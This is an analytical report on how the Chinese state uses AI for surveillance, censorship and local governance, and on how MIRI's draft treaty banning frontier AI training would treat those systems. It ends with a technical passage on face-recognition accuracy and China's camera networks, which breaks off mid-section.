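# China's surveillance, censorship and social governance AI under a worldwide ban on frontier AI

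## How the Chinese state uses AI at home, and why a ban raises a question

The Chinese government and the Communist Party that directs it use AI to recognise faces in the street, search police records, censor what people write and run local administration. Some of these uses are a decade old, while others rely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and have spread only since about 2023.

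Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the training of AI systems more capable than today's, because they think such systems could escape human control and kill everyone. The most detailed public text of such a frontier AI ban is a model treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty as a bargain led by the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A ban therefore needs Beijing's consent, which may depend partly on what Beijing expects to happen to its own AI at home.

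### Social governance and stability maintenance

Two official terms cover most of what these systems do. Social governance is the party-state's term for managing residents, disputes, services and risks to order at the local level. Much of this is routine work for local governments anywhere. Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) means preventing and suppressing protest, dissent and unrest.

Wang and Minzner, in *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*, trace the growth of stability maintenance to the early 1990s, when the central party authorities raised the rank of police chiefs within the party, gave the party's legal and security committees broader responsibilities, and made unrest count more heavily in evaluations of local officials. The last change probably matters most for technology, because a county leader whose career suffers after a protest has good reason to buy anything that might warn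 of the next one. In a version of the study that Minzner submitted to a US congressional commission, the two cautioned that China remained "far from a simple police state", but that assessment dates from the mid-2010s, before most of the newer systems existed.

Scholars disagree with officials about what social governance has become. When the party set up a Social Work Department in 2023, Li (2023), in *New CPC central dept to help modernize social governance*, reported in the state-run China Daily that it would promote volunteering, train social workers, respond to public complaints and look after neighbourhood administration. The anthropologist Frank Pieke, discussing the same department in *Back to the Future?* (2024), argues that under Xi Jinping social governance has come to put the party's dominance ahead of the autonomy of individuals and organisations. *Serving the people by controlling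 them*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, takes a position between these. It describes a model that combines Mao-era neighbourhood mobilisation, digital surveillance and services delivered by the party, and argues that repression is only part of the model's purpose.

### Who runs the systems

The Ministry of Public Security is the national police ministry. Public security bureaus in the provinces, cities and counties do the everyday policing under it, hold the records and run the command centres.

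The party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission sits above the police. Its members include the heads of the security agencies, the commander of the paramilitary People's Armed Police and the presidents of the supreme court and the state prosecution service. Party committees in the provinces, cities and counties have their own political-legal committees. The political scientist Minxin Pei studied these local committees because the central one discloses so little. Pei (2021), in *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster*, lists among their duties vetting officials for loyalty, coordinating surveillance of "key individuals" such as army veterans and petitioners (people who carry grievances to higher authorities), and overseeing the construction of camera networks and the grid system. The grid system divides neighbourhoods into small cells for staff to monitor and serve. Pei found six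 committee staff in a district of 140,000 people and 27 in a county of nearly 800,000. Offices of that size cannot operate a surveillance system, and Pei concludes that they coordinate and supervise while police, other agencies and neighbourhood party cells do the work.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had only a marginal part in AI policy before 2020. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how it then grew from a manager of online content into the dominant technology regulator, with authority over cybersecurity, data and algorithms. Its rules require private companies to police what appears on their own services, so it does not have to do all the censoring itself.

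Local governments pay for and run much of the rest, including city data platforms and many of the cameras, and no single office in Beijing operates the whole system. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. They call "intelligentization", the party's word for putting AI into security work, a workaround rather than a restructuring. If they are right, the leadership is using AI in place of an administrative reform it has not made, which would make AI harder to give up than an ordinary piece of equipment.

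The systems themselves fall into four families:

- Cameras feed software that matches faces, reads number plates and, in the newest versions, finds footage from a written description.
- Police data platforms pool camera images with noise readings, social media posts and reports from social services in order to flag incidents early, a design that China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) found in proposals from institutions across the country.
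- Censorship software scans text, images and video on Chinese platforms and removes banned material, often within seconds.
- In local administration, AI answers residents' questions about household registration, helps courts with their paperwork and gives city managers a combined picture of traffic and incidents.

### Two accounts of the same systems

Officials present all this as public safety and good service. Ji Jing (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main driver of the country's growing safety. The figure alone doesn't support that claim, because Ji offers no comparison between places with and without the systems, and crime falls for many reasons. The other examples are more concrete. Police models look for signs of fraud, such as frequent video calls from unknown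 accounts, and send warnings to local officers before the victim transfers money. In the city of Wuxi, robots answer questions about registration, immigration and traffic rules, and robotic dogs enter dangerous sites first. Ji also includes the national earthquake warning service, which reaches more than 400 million users, though it is unclear how much the service depends on AI.

Finding missing people is another common justification. When Hong Kong's police, a force separate from the mainland's, switched on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026, they told the party newspaper Global Times that it could help find children lost in crowds. *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the force also promised to have officers review whatever the software flagged and to keep personal data for no more than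 six months.

These accounts openly describe the political purpose. The Hong Kong force listed national security among the network's aims. In its summary of a government white paper, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes the people's security as the ultimate goal and political security as "the fundamental task". The white paper also claims one of the world's lowest homicide rates. In party usage, political security mainly means the party's own hold on power, which officials treat as part of the public good.

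Human-rights researchers see control of the population as the purpose of the Chinese state's AI. In *The party's AI*, written for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute with money from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is turning China's system of control into "a precision instrument" for managing the population. They trace its use from policing through the courts to the prisons, and warn that software which recommends judgements and sentences could entrench discrimination and make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. They accept that predictive policing and automated welfare decisions have injured people in democracies too, but in their view those harms came from neglect, while China's are intended. Intent is harder to show than effect, but official texts support their view, since Chinese rules define the safety of AI partly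 by its loyalty to "core socialist values" and to the stability of the state.

The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* summarises Financial Times reporting in which Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch says that AI gives the authorities an unprecedented capacity to monitor behaviour and that the thinking behind the system is becoming more sweeping. In the same report, Pei calls the older network reactive and poor at guessing the intentions of anyone who is not on a watch list.

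The two sides disagree less about the facts than one might expect. The same camera can find a lost child or a petitioner on a station platform. Either side could cite the statement in Ji's article that in the first half of 2026 police investigated over 170 cases of online rumours made with AI tools and dealt with more than 190 people. Ji places this under the fight against fraud and deception, but a critic would ask who decides what counts as a rumour. On the present evidence, the MERICS reading, in which better services and tighter control arrive together, fits more of the record than either account alone. If that is right, a ban could deprive Beijing of both the means of control and the services that make its rule more acceptable.

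### What the technical terms mean

Whether a ban would touch any of these systems depends on a few distinctions that people outside the field seldom need.

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Before a phone can recognise its owner's face, engineers in a data centre run a very large collection of photographs through a model and adjust the parameters until it can tell faces apart. Inference is running the finished model on a new input, as the phone does each time it unlocks. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, gives the example of inference in a self-driving car that recognises the signs on a street it has never travelled before.

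Post-training is further training of an existing model. For example, a bank might train a ready-made chatbot on its own letters so that it writes in the bank's style. Post-training usually costs far less than building the model did.

Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised the industry in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft agreement would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of that.

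DeepSeek-R1 is also an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek published its parameters and anyone can download, run or adapt it. A police bureau with a copy can keep using it without DeepSeek's help, even if DeepSeek withdraws the model, but it needs chips to run it on.

The last distinction is between narrow systems and general-purpose models. Face unlock is narrow because its model can only compare faces. A chatbot that can translate a letter and help with a child's homework is general-purpose. The distinction is not always clear. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, lets an officer search hours of video for a woman in a red hat. That is a narrow job, but the technology comes from the same research as chatbots.

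Most of the Chinese apparatus dates from the period of narrow AI. Singer and Sheehan note that in the years after 2017 China's leaders understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as speech recognition and computer vision for surveillance. They also note that Chinese firms dominated the world market for face recognition before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### The question

A ban of the kind that MIRI proposes aims at the next generation of general-purpose models. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement, signatories could go on developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Policing is not among the examples, but the summary doesn't exclude it. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, also want existing AI to stay in use. They count mass surveillance and police-state oppression among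 the dangers of advanced AI, and they concede that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. So the world could, in principle, stop frontier AI and leave China's surveillance and censorship much as they are. This raises the question of whether Beijing would see it that way, and whether its view would affect its decision to sign.

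One expectation is that the Chinese state would hardly care how a ban affected its surveillance and censorship. Face matching, number-plate reading and keyword filtering work with the models already running, and the open-weight language models that police and courts have begun to adopt are already on Chinese computers. A freeze might even suit the party by giving its regulators time to catch up. Singer and Sheehan show how recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and then chatbots each unsettled the party's control of information and led regulators to write new rules. If so, Chinese negotiators would ask for a sentence confirming that public security systems are exempt, and would bargain mainly over economic growth and military power.

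The opposite expectation is that Beijing would see a ban as a threat to its rule. Its police are moving away from narrow AI systems, so a list of what they use today understates what they plan to use. In Weber's account, the state first used surveillance to learn where people were, then AI began to advise officials on what to do, and now generative models may start to act on the party's behalf. His scenario of AI agents telephoning activists after a protest is conjecture, but camera networks are already shifting towards language models. Enforcement would also worry a security ministry, whatever the ban exempted. MIRI's scheme relies on locating AI chips and checking what they do, and some of those chips are in police data centres. On this view, Beijing would demand that inspectors stay out of those data centres, or would refuse the agreement altogether.

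Both expectations could hold for different parts of the state. A halt in frontier training poses little threat to a county police bureau with ten-year-old cameras, but a greater one to a ministry that relies on AI to make up for a bureaucracy it cannot unify.

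## What a worldwide ban would forbid, monitor and allow

Article I of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would commit signatories not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone else build it on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their rules limit the amount of computation used in a training run, which inspectors can measure. The rules take no account of county police bureaus or security ministries.

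Any unauthorised training run that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A police ministry that exceeded them while training a model to search video could not use that purpose as a defence.

### The training limits

The limits depend on the size of the run and on whether it builds a new model or adds training to an existing one.

| Computation in one run | Building a new model | Further training of an existing model | Time on 16 H100 chips |
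|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | No permission needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval | 7.3 to 73 days |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited | 73 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips is the largest group that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues give the training times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 73 days for 10²³ FLOP follows from them. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in a coarser 8-bit format. The drafters assume 8-bit training that uses half of the chips' capacity, or about 990 trillion operations a second per chip. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so 10²² FLOP takes roughly 630,000 seconds, or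 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years.

Someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips, at 2025 prices, could reach the lowest threshold unobserved in a week but would need two years to reach the highest. Reaching the highest would take 12 days with 1,000 chips and less than three hours with 100,000, which is why the drafters want large clusters monitored. Inspectors would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not make a run look smaller by changing the number format.

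Many well-known language models were trained with more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model released shortly before R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Training V3 on 16 H100s would have taken six years. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counts about 30 above 10²⁵, the first of which was GPT-4. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far looked harmless to the drafters.

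The cap may be less restrictive than these figures suggest. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research. Two years of progress at that rate after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 would divide the computation needed to match it by nine, to a little over 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a level at which training is legal but needs approval. A Chinese developer might therefore still be able to build a new model of about V3's standard, if the average rate applied to it and the monitors accepted the newer methods. The drafters expect such gains and set the cap low partly to leave a margin for them.

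### Getting approval for a medium-sized run

If the Ministry of Public Security wanted to train a new model on its own video using 5 × 10²² FLOP, it would first have to report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert secretariat, and provide all the training code, an estimate of the computation and access to all the training data. The body's staff would examine the data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and could refuse the run if the ministry held too much back. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The ministry could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

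Because some of this data would be personal or classified, the draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away. Even so, the technical body would share what it learned about declared runs with both Washington and Beijing, so American officials would find out what the Chinese police were training and probably on what data. The ministry seems unlikely to accept this for a system it cared about, and it would have a strong reason to keep its runs below 10²² FLOP, where it would need nobody's permission.

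An earlier version was less strict on this point. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would have let a government go ahead if its application received no answer within 30 days, although the monitoring agency could extend that period. The agency would also have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The later text gives the two leading powers more certainty about each other, but the Chinese police would lose some secrecy.

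### Models that already exist

Finished models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues think it is impossible to stop people running models whose parameters are already public, but possible to stop anyone from changing them much, which is why the limit on further training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Under Article II, any training on a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so the rule would cover a court that adapts DeepSeek-R1 to its own judgments. The court could use up to 10²² FLOP without approval, one four-hundredth of what R1 took, and up to 10²³ FLOP with approval. This should be enough for routine adaptation, but not for making an old model much stronger.

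The limits apply to each run, and neither Article II nor Article IV has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A bureau that retrained its model every month, each time using just under 10²² FLOP, would seem to comply. Negotiators would presumably notice this gap and close it.

A bigger uncertainty is whether governments would keep leaving inference alone. The drafters could be lenient about it because, as of August 2025, it was not clear that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. They accept that if a model were dangerous in ordinary use, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures.

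That judgement is already out of date. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reads their letter as a claim that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. If the employees are right, an agreement signed now might need to limit how people use the strongest existing models. The copies of DeepSeek in Chinese police stations are not among the strongest, but someone would have to check that they were the models the police said they were.

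### Restrictions on research

A cap on computation would not hold for long by itself, because of the yearly savings from better algorithms. Single inventions can save even more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by about seven times, according to the research that Scher and colleagues cite. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers four kinds of work:

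- methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, on scattered computers, or for evading the caps;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would class each research topic as controlled or banned. Work on controlled topics could continue under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help anyone abroad to do it.

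The draft agreement allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. The rule depends on how general the result is, regardless of the application's purpose. A police institute could legally build a better program for recognising people by their walk. But it could not develop a far cheaper way to train vision-language models, even if it only wanted to search camera footage, because the same method would help anyone building a general-purpose model.

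Many cases fall between those two. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how governments could check compliance with such rules, takes no position on where the boundary should be. Under the draft agreement, a research division with a representative from each government would draw it, so Chinese officials would have a say.

The earlier wording, *Article VIII* in If Anyone Builds It, restricted much more research. It covered any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that raised their capabilities or made AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. An engineer looking for a way to train models that would run more efficiently on police servers might have broken that rule. The November 2025 text applies only to significant gains in capability and dramatic savings in computation, so small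 improvements seem to fall outside it.

Work that doesn't change a model's parameters would be restricted even less. Both versions exclude techniques such as better prompting from their definition of the methods that create frontier models. A company could connect an existing language model to a police database, write instructions for it and sell the result. The technical body would, however, monitor new prompting methods that made old models perform much better.

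The restrictions on chips may be the part of this article that would set Beijing back most. Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, which produces some notable AI chips. The agreement would ban or closely supervise the research needed to improve them, limiting the prospect of better domestic chips for every state system that uses them.

Article IX would have each government set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A Chinese company that made both camera software and general-purpose models would be an obvious candidate for auditors. The drafters concede that tracking researchers is one way the agreement could enable authoritarian abuse. The Chinese state already has extensive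 experience tracking people, and the agreement would make tracking researchers an international obligation.

### Face recognition and the definition of AI

All of the training rules apply to "AI", which Article II defines as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or action in the physical, social or digital world. Facial recognition software fits that definition. Scher and colleagues call the definition "possibly too broad" and want a refined version to make clear that it excludes obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because, if an agreement banned only machine learning, researchers might look for another route to superintelligence that the agreement didn't cover.

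A Chinese negotiator would welcome the remark about image recognition, but it is a non-binding comment by the drafters. It also covers only one kind of safety, whether a system could lead towards superintelligence. A face-matching program that is safe in that sense can still help officers find a petitioner and put her on a train home.

Image recognition is also hard to define. A vision-language model that searches camera footage may be able to summarise a document or answer questions too, so negotiators could count it as image recognition or not. An exclusion for image recognition would exempt only the training of such systems, because the separate rule on chip clusters is based on computing capacity, whatever the chips are used for.

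No article of the draft agreement exempts or forbids police work, surveillance or censorship. The agreement defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, so a model that helps to jail a dissident does not count as dangerous. Yet the drafters include mass surveillance in their own list of AI risks. They suggest that governments might keep the restrictions in place until they had dealt with problems such as the concentration of power, but this condition for ending the halt would not govern anyone's conduct during it. The only promise about how AI is used comes in the suggested preliminaries to the agreement. In MIRI's outline, the United States and China would begin by jointly committing not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

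Under these rules, a narrow policing system trained with less than 10²² FLOP is legal however the definition is settled. The definition matters only for larger training runs, for which the Chinese police would have to seek approval, rely on an exclusion that does not yet exist, or ask for an exception.

### Exceptions and changes to the limits

Article IV lets the technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Policing could qualify, since the only stated test is safety.

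Under the newer draft, an Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, oversees the technical body, and each member can veto its decisions. The United States could block an exception for Chinese police models, whether from concern about human rights or to gain something in return, and China could block any American request. If Anyone Builds It had proposed a council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a two-thirds vote for each exception. Neither China nor the United States could have stopped an exception alone. Compared with that proposal, the newer draft gives China more control over what other countries may do, but makes any exception for its own police depend on the United States.

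In an urgent case the Director-General could also change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. China could therefore block a lasting cut, for example from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP, and the United States could block a lasting increase. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most such proposals expect the restrictions to end eventually, but that how to end them has received little attention. One simple way is to raise the cap each time the parties meet an agreed condition. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as a record of several years in solving the problem of aligning AI systems with human interests, but leave the details open and say that the halt could last for decades.

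Scher and colleagues also describe all their figures as best guesses, but the figures have not changed since publication. The agreement appeared again in July 2026, with the same abstract, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. MIRI's 2026 summary has the same three thresholds, and MIRI lists no version later than that of 18 November 2025 among its technical reports.

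### Weaker and stronger bans

Governments that wanted to restrain AI would have other designs to choose from, and the Chinese security agencies would fare very differently under them.

The mildest proposal is the "pacing" that the company employees asked for in July 2026. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would prepare for restraint without imposing any. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that governments should keep the ability to impose the MIRI scheme if they come to see frontier development as unacceptably risky. Chinese police models would be unaffected unless the US and Chinese governments decided to act.

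A ban on superintelligence alone would keep only Article I of the draft agreement. Beijing could sign it without changing anything the police do today, because no system they use comes near the definition. It would be a weak safeguard, because a developer might not know that a training run would produce superintelligence, and outsiders would have no grounds to intervene beforehand. The drafters measured computation for this reason.

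Many designs in between cap the computation used in training, and the level of the cap matters a great deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and those with a training cap set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁷, a developer could legally use about 250 times the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, so the Chinese state would be free to commission much stronger models than R1. As the cap comes down, the facilities that inspectors must find get smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for them would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

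Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a harsher treaty than the MIRI text. The cap is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but Miotti counts 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other formats. The main difference is that governments would have to prohibit deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system above the cap, for civilian or military purposes. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, both released after Miotti wrote, exceed the cap if operations are counted regardless of format. Police bureaus and courts that have installed R1 would therefore have to get rid of it. Miotti would also ban human-level AI, however little compute its training used, which would lead to disputes over whether the best existing models already qualify.

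Narrow systems would also get more attention under Miotti's proposal. Its definition of AI includes any system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, which covers face recognition. Governments would have to regulate the development and use of AI systems between 10²¹ FLOP (a tenth of MIRI's lowest threshold) and the cap. Miotti suggests measures such as outside audits and rules that protect "fundamental rights". These address human-rights researchers' concerns more directly than MIRI's thresholds do, but each government would write and enforce its own regulations, so they would probably constrain Beijing very little.

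The strongest option is to stop making AI chips altogether. Scher and colleagues consider this in their notes as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling both proved impossible. They also discuss destroying existing chips. Either step would make cheating slower. A government that broke an agreement while it still had its chips might reach superintelligence before others could react, whereas one that first had to rebuild the whole industry might need a decade or more. They still prefer to let production continue under monitoring, with a possible limit on annual output, because they think tracking is feasible and chips have many other uses.

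A halt in AI chip production would be the worst of these outcomes for the Chinese police, even if their systems were narrow. AI chips usually last only a few years. Once the spares ran out, the state would have to decide which systems to keep running, and a county using ageing chips for face recognition would have to compete with hospitals, banks and the army for replacements.

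## Cameras and face recognition

Face recognition software compares the faces in a camera image with photographs the police already hold. It runs a few fairly small models in sequence. Researchers have published similar models in enough detail to estimate how much training they take.

### From a camera image to an alert

*The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020) divides face recognition into detection, alignment and representation. A detection model draws a box around each face in the image. The software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to rotate and resize the face to a standard position. Finally, a larger model converts the adjusted picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the face. Errors in the early stages carry through to the later ones, so even an excellent recognition model cannot identify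 a small or badly lit face that the detector missed.

Engineers train the last model to produce nearly the same vector from two photographs of the same person, and different vectors from photographs of different people. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, the software crops each face to 112 by 112 pixels and turns it into 512 numbers. Each vector takes up about 2 kilobytes, according to *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a similar system. Vectors for all 1.4 billion people in China would therefore take up less than three terabytes and fit on one hard disk.

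To compare a face in the street with a face on a watch list, the software takes the two vectors, x and y, and computes their cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 for most pairs of strangers. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the people who set up the system, the operator gets an alert with the time and the camera's location. *City Sentinel* uses a threshold of 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72, although both use models from the ArcFace family. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people on the list but also raises more alerts about people who aren't on it.

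Comparing the vectors takes very little time. The Drishti design can search 50,000 faces in under two milliseconds.

The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) distinguishes verification from identification. Verification compares one face with one photograph, as when a station gate checks a traveller against her identity card. Identification compares one face with everyone on a list. Street cameras have to do identification, and most of the people they film are not on the list. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that any match the software returns for those people must be false.

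### Why false alerts multiply

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from around the world. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST's default false-match rate for comparing pairs of photographs is one in a million. At that rate, the software wrongly declares two different people to be the same person once in every million comparisons. A camera that checks each passer-by against a list makes one comparison for every name, so a false match becomes more likely as the list grows.

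Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, give the standard formula. If P₁ is the false-match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people on the list, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches somebody is

P_N = 1 − (1 − P₁)ᴺ

If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the police use a list of 10,000 people, the chance of a false match for each passer-by is just under 1 percent. If a million people pass the cameras in a day, the police get about 10,000 false alerts. If 20 people on the list also walk past and the software recognises 19 of them, only about one alert in 500 is correct. A list of 100 people would produce about 100 false alerts a day, and with a list of a million people the software would wrongly match about 630,000 of the million passers-by.

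The formula wrongly assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to produce a false match. When Drozdowski and colleagues tested an ArcFace model on photographs of about 13,000 people, false matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, and about ten times rarer between a woman and a man than within either sex. A mostly female list therefore produced many more false alerts about women. The study didn't test ethnicity, but the same reasoning should apply to a list of mainly Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in China's north-west. The software would then flag innocent Uyghurs more often than anyone else. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch says in Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* that Uyghurs already face questioning when they take trains and often cannot find a hotel that will accept them.

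Better software can greatly reduce the errors. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in NIST's tests the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, at a setting where one search in a thousand returned a false match. At that rate, a million passers-by would cause 1,000 false alerts. Chinese companies compete at this level. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* lists CloudWalk and SenseTime as leaders in several categories, including a search through 16 million police photographs.

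Those results come from police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at borders, and street cameras rarely take pictures that good. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) describes a point at which matching "breaks" and false identifications rise sharply as images get blurrier or lose pixels. Test sets can also be too small. The Drishti threshold comes from 200 pairs of faces, far too few to measure an error rate of one in a million.

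Longer lists make the problem worse even with good software, because they are more likely to contain a close lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites experiments on lists of 1,000 to 64,000 people in which accuracy fell steadily each time the list grew by the same factor. At one false match per million comparisons, a detective who compared one face with the whole Chinese population would get about 1,400 wrong names along with the right one. The right name would often come first, but NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images the scores were too weak to tell a true match from a false one, so a person had to decide.

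Police can manage these errors by keeping watch lists short, putting the best cameras at station gates and checkpoints, or having officers check each alert before anyone acts on it, as Hong Kong's police say they do. Checking 10,000 false alerts at ten seconds each would take 28 hours, so four or five people could get through a day's alerts. Stopping 10,000 people in the street would be much harder, so the errors limit automatic enforcement more than they limit surveillance.

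### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

Two national programmes put up most of the police cameras. Skynet (*Tianwang*) began in the mid-2000s and covers mainly cities. Sharp Eyes (*Xueliang*) followed in the mid-2010s and extended the cameras to towns and villages, where some residents could watch the footage on their own televisions. Its name comes from a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) quotes a 2017 Chinese magazine article that compared Skynet's 50,000 cameras to "50,000 sleepless police officers", though that number fits one large city better than the whole country.

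Estimates of the number of cameras in China vary widely. In 2017 Chinese state television reported more than 20 million cameras in Skynet. According to *The world’s largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* (McGregor, 2020), China had over half of the surveillance cameras in use worldwide. The German regional newspaper Walsroder Zeitung ran the headline *700 Millionen Kameras in China*, which would mean one camera for every two people.

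These figures probably don't measure the same thing. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that many estimates include private cameras, which are not necessarily connected to police networks. A total of 700 million, for example, may include shop cameras whose footage the police cannot see. It seems safe to say that China has the largest network in the world and that the police can directly watch only part of it, though any exact number for that part would be a guess.

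Purchasing records are more reliable evidence. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found coordination between the systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. McGregor reports from the same research that orders for surveillance equipment and its maintenance rose by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019. The notices record what officials wanted to buy, but not whether the equipment worked or whether anyone repaired it.

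A newer study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research organisation in Washington, covers more than 340,000 procurement records from Hong Kong, Inner Mongolia, Tibet and Xinjiang. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists some of the terms the researchers found in use. One describes identifying "non-Han persons", people outside China's ethnic majority, with its own alarm. Such a system sorts faces into groups without identifying individuals, so the police can use it on people who are not on any list. It is a small technical addition to ordinary face recognition.

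Cameras also have many uses that don't involve faces, such as reading number plates so that police can follow a moving car (The Star, *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch*, 2025). Face recognition in places outside the police's own network, such as ski resorts, has become another source of information. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a police platform that uses such records to build profiles of foreign visitors.

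### Searching footage with a sentence

Much of the equipment from the 2010s is wearing out. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, found local governments across China buying cameras and software that can interpret a scene as well as match a face. It drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and on interviews with people who knew the contracts. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, had told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing.

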